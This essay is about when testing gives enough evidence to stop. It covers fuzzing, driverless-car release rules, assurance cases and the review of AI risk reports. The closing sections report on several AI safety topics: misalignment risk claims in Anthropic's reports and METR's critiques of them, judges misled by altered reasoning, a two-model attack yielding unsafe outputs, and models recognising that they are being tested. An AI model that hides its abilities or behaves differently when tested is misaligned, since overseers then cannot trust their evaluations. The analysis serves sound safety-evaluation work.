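Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how returns from testing diminish, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time took far more, because each additional bug multiplied the number needed by a roughly constant factor. They simulated thousands of machines by rescaling the times in their records, as if inputs had arrived faster and the machines had shared every discovery instantly, so real testing would need more machines than they reported.

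In an imaginary case that illustrates the law, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then uses 100 times as many and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes these, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines, another 100-fold increase, to find at most five more in a month.

This happens because some faults are much rarer than others. Suppose the robot has one fault that appears once in 1,000 deliveries, another that appears once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Testers find the common faults quickly. After that, each doubling of the number of tests reveals about one more fault. If testers repair each fault when they find it, the faults still hidden after n tests cause a failure in about 1.4/n of deliveries. Doubling the number of tests therefore halves the remaining failure rate, but each halving requires as many new tests as have already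 been run.

The pattern is empirical and has exceptions. For three of the six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with AFL, even increasing the number of machines exponentially was not enough to keep finding new test cases worth saving at a steady rate. On one program, discoveries by another measure unexpectedly sped up after a slow phase. If all faults were equally rare, the pattern would not hold at all, and testers would find most of them at about the same time.

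### A stopping rule for simulated driving

Many testers stop after a series of tests shows no new kind of failure, but a short series is weak evidence that none remain. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure, 50 tests in a row will show none about 60 per cent of the time. Testers who decide after every test whether to stop also have many chances to encounter such a series.

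*WM-Cov* therefore combines several conditions. It concerns simulators built on world models, which generate the surroundings and let other road users react to the car under test. For one type of scenario, such as crossing an intersection without traffic lights, testers may stop when:

- coverage has grown by less than a set amount over a recent window of runs;
- fewer than a set number of new kinds of failure have appeared in that window;
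- the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrower than a set width;
- simulator errors have spoiled no more than a set share of runs;
- no required category still lacks evidence.

The condition on simulator errors is there because the dangerous events a simulator generates are often spurious. Of 1,219 apparently dangerous events in one simulator, 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop at a gap in the digital map. When the researchers picked 100 events purely to maximise coverage, 17 were valid failures and 58 were artefacts. Their own selection method found 99 valid failures and no artefacts, but it had the advantage of penalising events already labelled as artefacts.

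In a demonstration on a prepared pool of runs, the rule allowed testers to stop after 66 runs, compared with 109 when they selected runs for coverage alone. The description mentions coverage, new failures and artefacts, but not the width of the uncertainty interval, which is the condition that matters most for a safety claim. Even 66 representative runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 4.5 per cent.

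The rule also requires testers to agree on which failures are new. In an audit of 141 events, labels matched exactly for only 41 per cent, mainly because of disagreements about duplicates. The rule identifies when more simulation of one scenario type adds little, which helps a team decide where to test next. The researchers do not claim to show that any amount of testing is sufficient for safety.

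### Putting a price on the bugs that remain

None of these measures includes money. In 1988, the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows treated when to stop testing as an economic decision. A later note with the same title as their paper, *When Should One Stop Testing Software?*, explains their rule and applies it to simulated data.

Let f be the cost of another day of testing, including the income lost by not releasing the product. Let c be the extra cost of repairing a bug after release instead of before. Each bug has the same small chance μ of turning up on a given day, so if M bugs remain, testers can expect to find about μM tomorrow. Another day is worth its cost as long as the expected saving, c × μM, exceeds f. They should stop when

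M = f ÷ (cμ)

The testers can't observe M, but they can estimate it from k, the number of bugs found so far. By day t they should have found a fraction 1 − e^(−μt) of all the bugs, so about k ÷ (e^(μt) − 1) remain. They stop on the first day when this estimate is at most f ÷ (cμ).

In the simulated example, the program starts with 1,250 bugs, although the testers don't know this, and μ is about 0.0192. A day of testing costs as much as five late repairs, so f/c is 5. Under the rule, testing can stop when about 261 bugs (5 ÷ 0.0192) remain. The testers reach that point on day 82, after finding 989 bugs.

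If late bugs cost five times more, f/c falls to 1 and only about 52 may remain. The number remaining after t days is about 1,250 × e^(−μt), which reaches 52 on about day 166. The same calculation gives a third case, in which late bugs cost ten times as much as in the first:

| Cost of a testing day, in late repairs | Stop on day | Bugs found | Bugs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82 | 989 | 261 |
| 1 | 166 | 1,198 | 52 |
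| 0.5 | 202 | 1,224 | 26 |

Testing for the extra 84 days between the first two rows finds 209 more bugs. At the original prices, finding those bugs is worth about 42 days of testing, so the extension loses money. It becomes worthwhile at the higher price, where the same bugs are worth 209 days.

The number of bugs left at release does not depend on how many there were at the start. A program with twice as many bugs would need another 36 days of testing, but the testers would release it with the same number remaining. The result therefore depends heavily on the costs. *Game and Decision Models for Software Testing* (Ruggeri and Soyer, 2017) notes that misjudged costs are a known weakness of such models, and that researchers have studied how far they shift the release date.

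The simple version is also optimistic because it treats all bugs as equally easy to find. Suppose 50 of the 1,250 bugs take 100 times as long to find as the others. By day 166, the testers would have found nearly all the easy ones but only one or two of the hard ones. Their curve of discoveries would have flattened as usual, and they would estimate that about 50 bugs remained when there were nearly 100. Dalal and Mallows extended their theory to several classes of bug, but testers still need some way to learn that a hard class exists.

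### Few discoveries can still mean many failures

A failure that occurs once in a million deliveries has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If the fleet makes a billion deliveries, it will happen about 1,000 times. Failures that testing rarely finds can therefore still do a lot of harm, because the harm also depends on how often people use the system and how bad each failure is.

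The robot with ever rarer faults shows how much this matters. Suppose a test costs $1 and each failure in service costs $10,000. The maker wants to minimise the cost of n tests plus the cost of the failures that remain over N deliveries:

n + 10,000 × 1.4N/n

The total is lowest when n is the square root of 14,000 × N. For a small operator planning a million deliveries, that is about 120,000 tests, which leave about 12 failures. For an operator planning a billion, it is about 3.7 million tests, which leave about 370. After 120,000 tests, both operators would be finding new faults at the same low rate, but only the small one would be right to stop, because the large one would have done about 3 per cent of the testing it needs.

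Testers can address this by multiplying the discovery probability by the expected number of uses before deciding whether that probability is low enough. They can also look at severity directly. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of rare extremes to extrapolate how much a program's runs might differ in resource use at most, instead of counting new kinds of behaviour. For the delivery robot, testers could similarly estimate how hard the worst collision might be from the speeds of milder ones.

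### Limited staff and test ranges

Even if another test would be useful, a different test might be more useful. If a team with ten engineers and one track spends an extra month on the robot's well-tested steering, it can't use that month to test the night camera, which hasn't been tested at all. On this view, a team should stop testing a component as soon as its staff could prevent more harm by working on something else. This is a stronger argument than saying the team lacks the money for more tests, because it would apply to a team of any size.

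In 2018, Böhme reported that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, gave each open-source project roughly the same machine time, although some projects yielded nothing new after a few hours and others kept yielding for days. Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, trained a model to estimate whether a day's changes to a program had introduced a security flaw, which happened on only 2.3 per cent of the days in their data. They then simulated extra fuzzing sessions on the days with higher predicted risk. One such strategy needed 92 extra sessions per flaw found, whereas a simple rule that ignored the predictions needed 172.

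Kato and colleagues also describe an earlier system that ended 24-hour fuzzing runs 6 to 12 hours early, based on predictions and on coverage levelling off. On average, it missed less than half a bug per run. Stopping early is worthwhile if testing another program in the saved time finds more bugs than were missed, and if the missed bugs are no worse than the ones found instead.

The objection is that a shortage of testing resources justifies moving testers, but not releasing the product. If the track is fully booked and the night camera can't be tested, the maker can keep the robot indoors after dark. The evidence is still thin, even if a staff shortage is the reason. Flaws that testing misses can also last a long time. Kato and colleagues cite a study of OSS-Fuzz in which bugs were repaired a median of 324 days after they were introduced, although developers typically repaired them within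 two days of detection.

### The cost of delay

Testing can lead to deaths if it delays a system that would have prevented them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates this effect on American roads. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They improve until they are about 90 per cent safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

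Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in all of them, though not always in the first years. The difference averaged 26,000 lives for each year of delay.

The argument for early release still holds if the first cars turn out to be moderately less safe than expected. Suppose they were 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers and covered 5 per cent of all miles. With about 37,000 road deaths a year, as in 2016, they would cause roughly 185 extra deaths annually. Most of the benefit comes later, when improved cars do most of the driving. The argument therefore depends more on whether early release brings about that improvement than on whether the first cars are slightly safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

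Kalra and Groves assume that wide deployment speeds up improvement, because cars that drive more miles supply more experience to learn from. But a company can collect experience without selling cars to everyone. Waymo gathered both experience and safety evidence by expanding city by city. Testers also usually have to decide whether to test for a few more months, so a twenty-year wait is a poor comparison. If the developers keep improving the car during those months, the delay does less harm than the average suggests.

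Kalra favours a safety level between barely better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. She also notes that there was no accepted way to tell when a particular car had reached a given level of safety. This limits the argument's use as a reason to stop testing, because the maker needs test results to know that delaying its product would lead to more deaths. A maker whose robot is more dangerous than a human courier can cite the same model. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of a driverless vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the work.

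### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, this has meant that they must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call a risk that meets this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

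The ALARP principle lets a maker stop testing when another round would cost grossly more than the harm it could be expected to prevent. It is the most demanding of the resource arguments. Under Dalal and Mallows's rule, testing stops when costs and benefits are equal, whereas ALARP requires the maker to continue well past that point. The law sets no single figure for gross disproportion. If a maker used a ratio of ten to one, late bugs would in effect count ten times as much, and testing in the simulated example would end on day 202 instead of day 82.

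A maker can't compare costs with risks without an estimate of the risk. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) gives an example from a British defence laboratory. A system fails if part C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical back-up both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the back-up 1 in 100. Engineers who cannot measure the software's reliability sometimes enter an implausibly low failure rate for it, such as 10^−31, which makes part C look like the only problem worth working on. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, and the failures are independent, the software and its back-up fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as part C.

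A maker who stops because the tests no longer find anything may therefore be spending money on the wrong part. ALARP also applies to every precaution, not just testing. The cost of another 100,000 test deliveries might be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, while lowering the robot's top speed costs almost nothing. The maker may then stop testing but must slow the robot down.

### Who pays and who bears the risk

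A maker deciding when to stop testing counts its own costs. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), a sequel to their first paper, Dalal and Mallows give the examples of lost business during testing, and dissatisfied customers and repairs after release. That list may be complete for a telephone billing program. For the delivery robot, it leaves out harm to pedestrians, who neither bought the robot nor chose how long to test it.

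Competition widens the gap between a company's loss from delaying release and the public's. In a model that Ruggeri and Soyer review, two companies make software for the same tasks, and any sale one makes is lost to the other, so each has a reason to release first. The company that waits loses income, but the public may lose nothing if the rival's product is just as good. Part of what a company counts as the cost of delay is therefore a transfer to its rival.

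Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that software release rules do not carry over directly to systems that can kill. They expect policymakers to decide when such a system is safe enough and manufacturers to decide how to test it. In their model, the manufacturer gains a reward for demonstrating safety and incurs a penalty for every dangerous incident during testing. In the simplest case, with one round of tests, it is never optimal to schedule so many tests that the expected penalties exceed the reward. A manufacturer with a poor record may therefore find no further testing worthwhile, but that is not a reason to approve its product.

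One remedy is to include harm to other people in c, the cost of a late bug. The maker then tests longer but still weighs deaths against the cost of testing. In the example of the robot with ever rarer faults, suppose each failure kills someone and the maker counts each death as a $10 million loss. For a billion deliveries, the cheapest plan is to run about 120 million tests, and about 12 people die.

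Ruggeri and Soyer describe an alternative in which the maker minimises cost subject to a minimum reliability. A regulator could set that minimum, and the maker could then cut only the testing beyond what is needed to meet it. Morton and colleagues mention a related rule from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, under which testing ends only when the probability of no failure in a set number of further tests is high enough. This rule proved more conservative than one based on confidence in the failure rate. Under either approach, the maker has to produce evidence of reliability before its own costs can justify stopping.

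### When new faults keep arriving

Most of these rules treat a program as a pond that testers gradually empty of fish. Dalal and McIntosh (1994), in *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, called the assumption that code stays frozen during testing common and usually unwarranted. They tracked a telecommunications system of about 7 million lines while its developers added or changed code almost every night for 198 days. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reprints their data and explains the model:

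faults left now = faults left before × e^(−μ × staff-days of testing) + q × new or changed lines

The first term on the right shrinks as testers find faults, and the second adds the faults that arrive with new code. The data implied about 25 new faults per 10,000 lines. By the end, testers had found 870 faults, and the model estimated that about 145 remained. With μ at about 0.002 per staff-day, finding half of those would have taken nearly 350 more staff-days, even if the developers had added no more code.

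The daily records show how misleading a low rate of discovery can be:

| Staff-days of testing | Lines added or changed by the end | Faults found in the period | Faults per staff-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 61 | 91,000 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 506 to 812 | 322,000 | 259 | 0.85 |
| 1,231 to 1,337 | 342,000 | 28 | 0.26 |

*Calculated from Dalal and McIntosh's data, as reprinted by the National Research Council.*

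Testers found faults slightly more slowly in the first period than in the last. Under a rule based only on the rate of discovery, they could have stopped after 61 staff-days, when 858 of the faults they eventually found were still undiscovered or not yet introduced. The model avoids this mistake because it includes the amount of new code. The National Research Council considers the model's fit very good but wants it checked on independent data, and warns that no model of this family predicts accurately in every case.

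If learning adds faults at a steady rate, the number remaining eventually stops falling. Suppose it adds two a day to the simulated program with 1,250 bugs, and testers find 1.92% of the remaining bugs each day. The total settles at 2 ÷ 0.0192, or about 104, because at that level testers also find two a day. The rule allows only 52 when late bugs are expensive, so testing never meets the condition for stopping. Testing becomes a running cost like maintenance, and the maker has to decide whether the product is worth that cost. Slowing the arrival of faults may be cheaper than finding them faster. Halving the rate at which learning adds faults would halve the number remaining, as would doubling the percentage that testers find each day.

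Dalal and McIntosh could predict how many faults each change would add by counting lines of code. A robot that learns in operation has no comparable measure, since a large change to its parameters may be harmless while one stored note about a gate may cause a collision. Learning may also remove faults, as some of the experiments on assistants with memory suggest. To use the equation, a tester would need data on how many faults past updates had added and removed, and would have to assume that future updates would be similar.

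### Whether cheaper tests move the limit

AI can now generate test scenarios, which makes each additional test cheaper, so testing should be worth continuing for longer. In the simulated example, cutting the daily cost of testing by 90% moves the stopping point from day 82 to day 202 and leaves 26 bugs instead of 261. If AI instead helped testers find bugs ten times as fast, they would also stop with 26 bugs left, but on day 20.

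The gain is smaller when some faults are much rarer than others. For the robot with ever rarer faults, cutting the cost of each test to a hundredth justifies running ten times as many, which reduces failures to a tenth. Total spending on tests also falls, but there are always rarer faults left to find.

These calculations assume that the whole cost of a test falls, including the cost of checking the result. In Ashmore's automated test system, each processor core could run the software about a million times a second but could test only 320 cases a second, because checking the answers took almost all the time. Producing test inputs instantly would have made little difference to that rate. Generated driving scenes also need checking, since someone must separate real failures from artefacts. At the rate in WM-Cov's set of 1,219 events, a reviewer would examine 2.3 events for every valid one.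 An AI judge could do this faster, but testers would need more failure-free runs to make up for any failures it missed.

Better tests can help more than cheaper ones. Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results pointed out that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed. A generator that uses the format of a program's input can reach more code with a fraction of the computing power. Similarly, an AI system that generated a scene with a child on a scooter emerging from behind a van could expose a fault that millions of random scenes would miss. However, its discovery probability would apply only to the scenes it can produce. If it was trained on the same street videos as the robot, both could lack the same rare situations, and a long run without discoveries would partly reflect that shared gap.

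Generated scenes also don't make physical trials cheaper. The maker still has to pay for an hour on a wet track or a week of testing in icy weather to find out whether the simulated robot brakes like the real one. As simulation gets cheaper, more of the remaining uncertainty will be about the simulator's accuracy, so the maker may do better to spend its savings on track time than on another million scenes.

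## How do testers decide in practice that the evidence is enough?

Statistical bounds and cost-based stopping rules each answer one clearly stated question. A company about to release a driverless car faces hundreds of questions at once, some of which it can't express as numbers, and it usually has a launch date to meet. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people in the industry how they decide that the evidence is enough.

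### What testers at driving companies report

The researchers interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Belgium, Britain and Japan. The practitioners included system testers, engineers and a managing director, and had worked in industry for 2 to 14 years. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered how the company tests, what it requires before moving on, and what makes testing difficult.

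To judge a single round of tests, one engineering manager compared the results with requirements the team had set beforehand. Two other interviewees used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether to continue testing. When it was unclear whether the evidence was enough, some relied partly on experience.

When testing the whole vehicle, two interviewees looked for what Song and colleagues call data saturation, which means that the cars have driven far enough and have kept behaving as expected over that distance. One described releasing cars in stages, each with a mileage target. The other found it hard to say how much driving shows that a system is mature. The distance needed depends on the type of failure. By the 3/p rule, 100,000 kilometres without a failure supports a claim of at most about one failure per 33,000 kilometres, which may be acceptable for scraped bumpers but not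 for deaths.

The managing director treated official certification scenarios as a minimum and the record of human drivers as a higher standard. A car can pass certification and still fall short of human drivers, because certification covers only scenarios chosen in advance.

Budgets also determine when testing ends. A tester and a product engineer said that shortages of time and equipment could reduce coverage or make teams accept known limitations. This differs from applying a cost-based stopping rule, because if the schedule alone sets the end date, testing stops regardless of how much risk remains.

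Two practical problems can make the evidence look better than it is. One tester described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and that the team struggled to reproduce under identical conditions. If a fault appears once in 200 runs, 50 clean runs after an attempted repair prove little, since they would occur 78 per cent of the time even if the repair had done nothing. A senior engineer said that learned software may also behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer, so tests run before compression may not show how the version in the car behaves.

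Song and colleagues found no universal threshold for enough evidence. Their interviewees combined requirements, measurements, benchmarks and judgement, but reported no generally effective way to define "safe enough". They also had no established method for telling when their scenarios covered enough driving situations.

The researchers interviewed only nine people, seven of whom were existing contacts or came through earlier collaborations. Appeals on LinkedIn and X brought in nobody. The researchers relied on what interviewees told them and did not inspect test records. Even a random sample of nine would have about a 7.5 per cent chance of missing a practice that a quarter of companies follow. The study is therefore better evidence that companies weigh several criteria than that no company has a firm rule.

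### A short assurance case

One interviewee organised the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument linking a safety claim to the evidence for it. Engineers often draw these cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims and evidence as linked boxes. The maker of the delivery robot might begin with this one:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry pavements in daylight, the present version strikes a pedestrian less than once in 100,000 kilometres. |
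| Evidence | Staff stepped in front of the robot 20,000 times on a track, and it always stopped. Street logs show that someone steps into its path about once in 10 kilometres. |
| Argument | Over 100,000 kilometres, the robot will meet about 10,000 people in its path. It satisfies the claim if it hits fewer than one in 10,000 of them. |
| Remaining doubt | The staff were all adults, and the logs came from quiet streets. |

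Twenty thousand clean trials are too few to support the maker's claim. At 95 per cent confidence, they support an upper limit of one collision in about 6,700 encounters, or 1.5 collisions in 100,000 kilometres. The maker needs 30,000 clean trials or a weaker claim. If people on busier streets step out every 5 kilometres, the maker would need 60,000 clean trials for the same claim.

More trials with the same staff would not resolve the doubt about children. The maker could test with child-sized dummies, keep the robot away from schools, or record the doubt and name the person who accepts it.

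Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument connecting them give only the appearance of assurance. They also distinguish the decision to field a system from the testing and evaluation that inform it. That decision depends on operational need, cost and schedule as well, and someone outside the test organisation usually makes it. That person may release the system even if a tester reports that the evidence falls short of the claim. A written case at least shows which doubts they accepted.

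### Release criteria and standards for driverless cars

The managing director in the nine-company study complained that developers rarely share comparable results or evaluation procedures. Waymo is a partial exception because it has published the framework it uses to judge whether new driving software is ready. The framework's overall criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how the car industry's main safety standard defines safety.

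Waymo looks for hazards in the vehicle's equipment (such as a failed sensor), its driving behaviour (such as a misjudged gap in traffic) and the daily running of the service (such as a mistake by support staff). It assesses each candidate release against several kinds of evidence, including tests of collision avoidance, collision rates predicted from simulated driving, and checks on cybersecurity. A low average crash rate can't make up for a security hole, because the company reviews them separately.

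One benchmark is a model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the road. In 2022, Waymo reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 75 per cent of the crashes, and the model driver avoided 62.5 per cent. The model is a harder benchmark than the average human crash rate, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers have already had, so they would not reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

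Three published standards shape safety work of this kind:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken connection to the brakes.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but mistakes a white lorry for the sky.
- UL 4600, first published in 2020, asks the maker of an autonomous product for a complete safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and lists the topics that it should address.

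None of them states how many collisions are acceptable. UL 4600 leaves the maker to define and defend its own target. Waymo has published the kinds of criteria it uses but not all its pass marks, so outsiders don't know how much evidence it requires.

### One-sided evidence and independent review

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because a team that has to show its robot is safe will look for evidence of safety. It might collect thousands of clean runs along an open pavement and never try a narrow one lined with doorways. Leveson prefers analyses that begin with the accident and work backwards. A team working out how the robot could kill someone would probably start with the narrow pavement.

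The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports this criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". The people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

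Defenders of assurance cases reply that an independent reviewer can look for evidence that the authors left out. A written argument makes this easier, because the reviewer can attack each step. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to check the work properly. Independence therefore helps only if the reviewer has the time, access and motivation to find mistakes.

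AI developers have begun to publish cases of this kind with outside reviews. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw an unredacted version and reviewed two successive drafts. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second draft.

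A reviewer may also reject the argument. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but someone who read only Anthropic's report might have thought the question was settled.

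### Combining different kinds of evidence

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook states that no single test method can produce enough evidence for a comprehensive assurance argument. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations do so by simplifying them, and the most realistic tests are too slow and expensive to cover many. The guidebook therefore recommends a mixture, which for the delivery robot might include:

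| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation faster than real time | How the software behaves in up to trillions of scenarios | Whether the real robot behaves the same way |
| Simulation on the robot's own processor | Whether it decides to brake in time | Whether its camera sees the person |
| Mathematical analysis of the design | That the hatch stays shut while the wheels turn | Whether the machine matches the design |
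| Trials on a closed track | How real brakes and sensors perform | Situations that nobody staged |
| Trials in realistic use | How the robot copes with ordinary streets and customers | Rare events |
| Runtime monitor | Whether a limit is reached during a delivery, so that the robot can stop | Dangers that the monitor can't detect |

*The methods are from the Department of Defense's guidebook; the robot examples are illustrative.*

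Tests should widen in scope as they become more realistic. The guidebook advises teams to begin with one component, such as a person detector and its camera, then move to the whole perception system, the complete machine, and finally groups of machines. This helps engineers locate a fault while it is still cheap to repair. However, the guidebook warns that even tests of the assembled parts may not reveal every behaviour that emerges in real surroundings.

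Suppose the robot makes 10 million simulated crossings and has 200 collisions, or one in 50,000. In 150 of the collisions, someone stepped out of a doorway while the sun was low. There were 7,500 crossings of this type, so their collision rate in simulation is 2 per cent.

The team then stages 300 doorway crossings on a track with dummies. The simulator predicts about six collisions, but the robot has 18. If the simulator understates this danger by a factor of three, the 150 doorway collisions should have been 450, and the overall rate becomes 500 in 10 million, or one in 20,000. This estimate needs both methods, because the track trials did not show how often people step out of doorways in low sun, and the simulator underestimated how often the robot would collide with them.

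The other 50 collisions in the new estimate still come straight from the simulator. If the simulator also misrepresents dogs or bicycles, the doorway trials won't reveal it. The assurance case should therefore record which parts of the estimate the team has checked against real trials, because readers can't tell this from a single combined figure.

According to the guidebook, the process can be complex and expensive and needs considerable expertise, but the savings from fewer late repairs and failures should greatly outweigh these costs. Teams must also adapt the mixture to their own system, so following the guidebook doesn't produce a standard amount of evidence for comparing programmes.

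### Agents with open-ended goals, tools and actions

The delivery robot has one job and a fixed set of parts. A language-model agent may receive only a goal, then choose its own steps, information and tools. From their review of military testing practice, Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions that established methods make about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all eight. Four of the assumptions concern the openness of an agent's goals, tools and actions:

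| What testers assume | How an agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test one example of each. | An agent proposes two transfers of military units. One moves a maintenance team. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. A tester who treats both as "reassignments" may examine only the harmless one. |
| They can specify the inputs. | An agent that tracks ships chooses which sensors to consult. When testers change the conditions, it may change its sources too, so they can't tell which change affected the result. |
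| They know which systems it will connect to. | An ally's system joins the network after certification, with its own rules of engagement. |
| Its objective stays the same. | An agent reorders a commander's priorities. It may have responded to new intelligence or misunderstood the orders, and the output looks the same either way. |

*Adapted from the command scenarios of Richard and colleagues.*

The other assumptions are that repeated trials come from the same stable process, that results stay current until someone declares a change, that tests of components predict how the whole system will behave, and that a human operator can intervene in time. Repeated trials are harder to interpret because each step an agent takes affects the next. If an agent performs each of 20 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes all 20 correctly only 82 per cent of the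 time. In practice, an early mistake can also make later ones more likely.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker who combined two language models obtained unsafe outputs in 43 per cent of cases, though the models complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked individually. This shows that testing models separately can miss a large danger that appears when they work together. The 43 per cent figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the attacker was deliberately looking for a harmful combination.

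Human supervision is also difficult to test. Suppose an officer approves 99 per cent of an agent's recommendations. The recommendations may be excellent, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject recommendations. Testers could also insert recommendations they know are bad and count how many the officer rejects.

Testers can still make narrower claims. Richard and colleagues suggest limiting an agent to a defined role, checking the path it took as well as its final answer, measuring how much its behaviour varies between runs, and blocking forbidden actions. For example, a separate program could stop every strike order that lacks a recorded human authorisation. Testers could verify this rule without predicting the agent's reasoning, because the program checks each order just before it goes out. They would still have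 to show that every order passes through the program and that the authorisation is genuine. A goal such as "protect the convoy" is much harder to turn into a rule that a program can enforce.

Checking an agent's path can require reading thousands of long records, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. These judges can be misled. In work that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. Testers should try a judge on records with known faults before relying on its verdicts. Richard and colleagues consider such judges better suited to exploration than to certification.

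The military scenarios are invented, and Richard and colleagues ran no tests on fielded agents. They inferred most of the problems by comparing the properties of agents with public descriptions of test methods, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The argument shows where a tester needs extra evidence, but not how often military agents fail.

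### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have to make similar judgements about their own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes several claims about misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what developers intend. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. The company rated the overall risk in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

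Anthropic bases its claim that undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that some of these alone make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" and that others make it "unlikely". Whether they justify the stronger claim together depends on how independent they are. Suppose an assessor begins with a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and each of two checks would miss the fault a third of the time. If the checks are independent, passing both reduces the chance to 1.2 per cent. If they always miss the same faults, it falls only to 3.6 per cent.

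In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

The maker of the delivery robot could make the same kind of argument about speed. If the motor can't drive the robot faster than walking pace, the maker needs no evidence about the software to show that the robot won't hit anyone at 50 kilometres an hour. But the argument no longer holds if someone fits a stronger motor. Similarly, a risk assessment that relies on a model's limited abilities provides little evidence about the risks of its more capable successors.

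Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out" dangerous misalignment in the models. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a method would probably give a result of "low" even when the risk was higher, that result is weak evidence that the risk is low.

The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find weaknesses in the company's argument but could not search its records for evidence the report left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers say its comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions.

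METR had much more access for its next assessment, but readers could see less of the evidence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence, even though the review is partly meant to reduce their reliance on the company's judgement.

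The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing such claims is premature, because companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Driverless cars have fewer problems of this kind, because companies, insurers and researchers can all count crashes and compare them with human drivers' crashes. Language model developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they must rely more on tests.

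### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a brake, a language model may detect that it is being tested, for example because a scenario is too neat, a company's name is fictional or an opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this may happen more often than the company believes.

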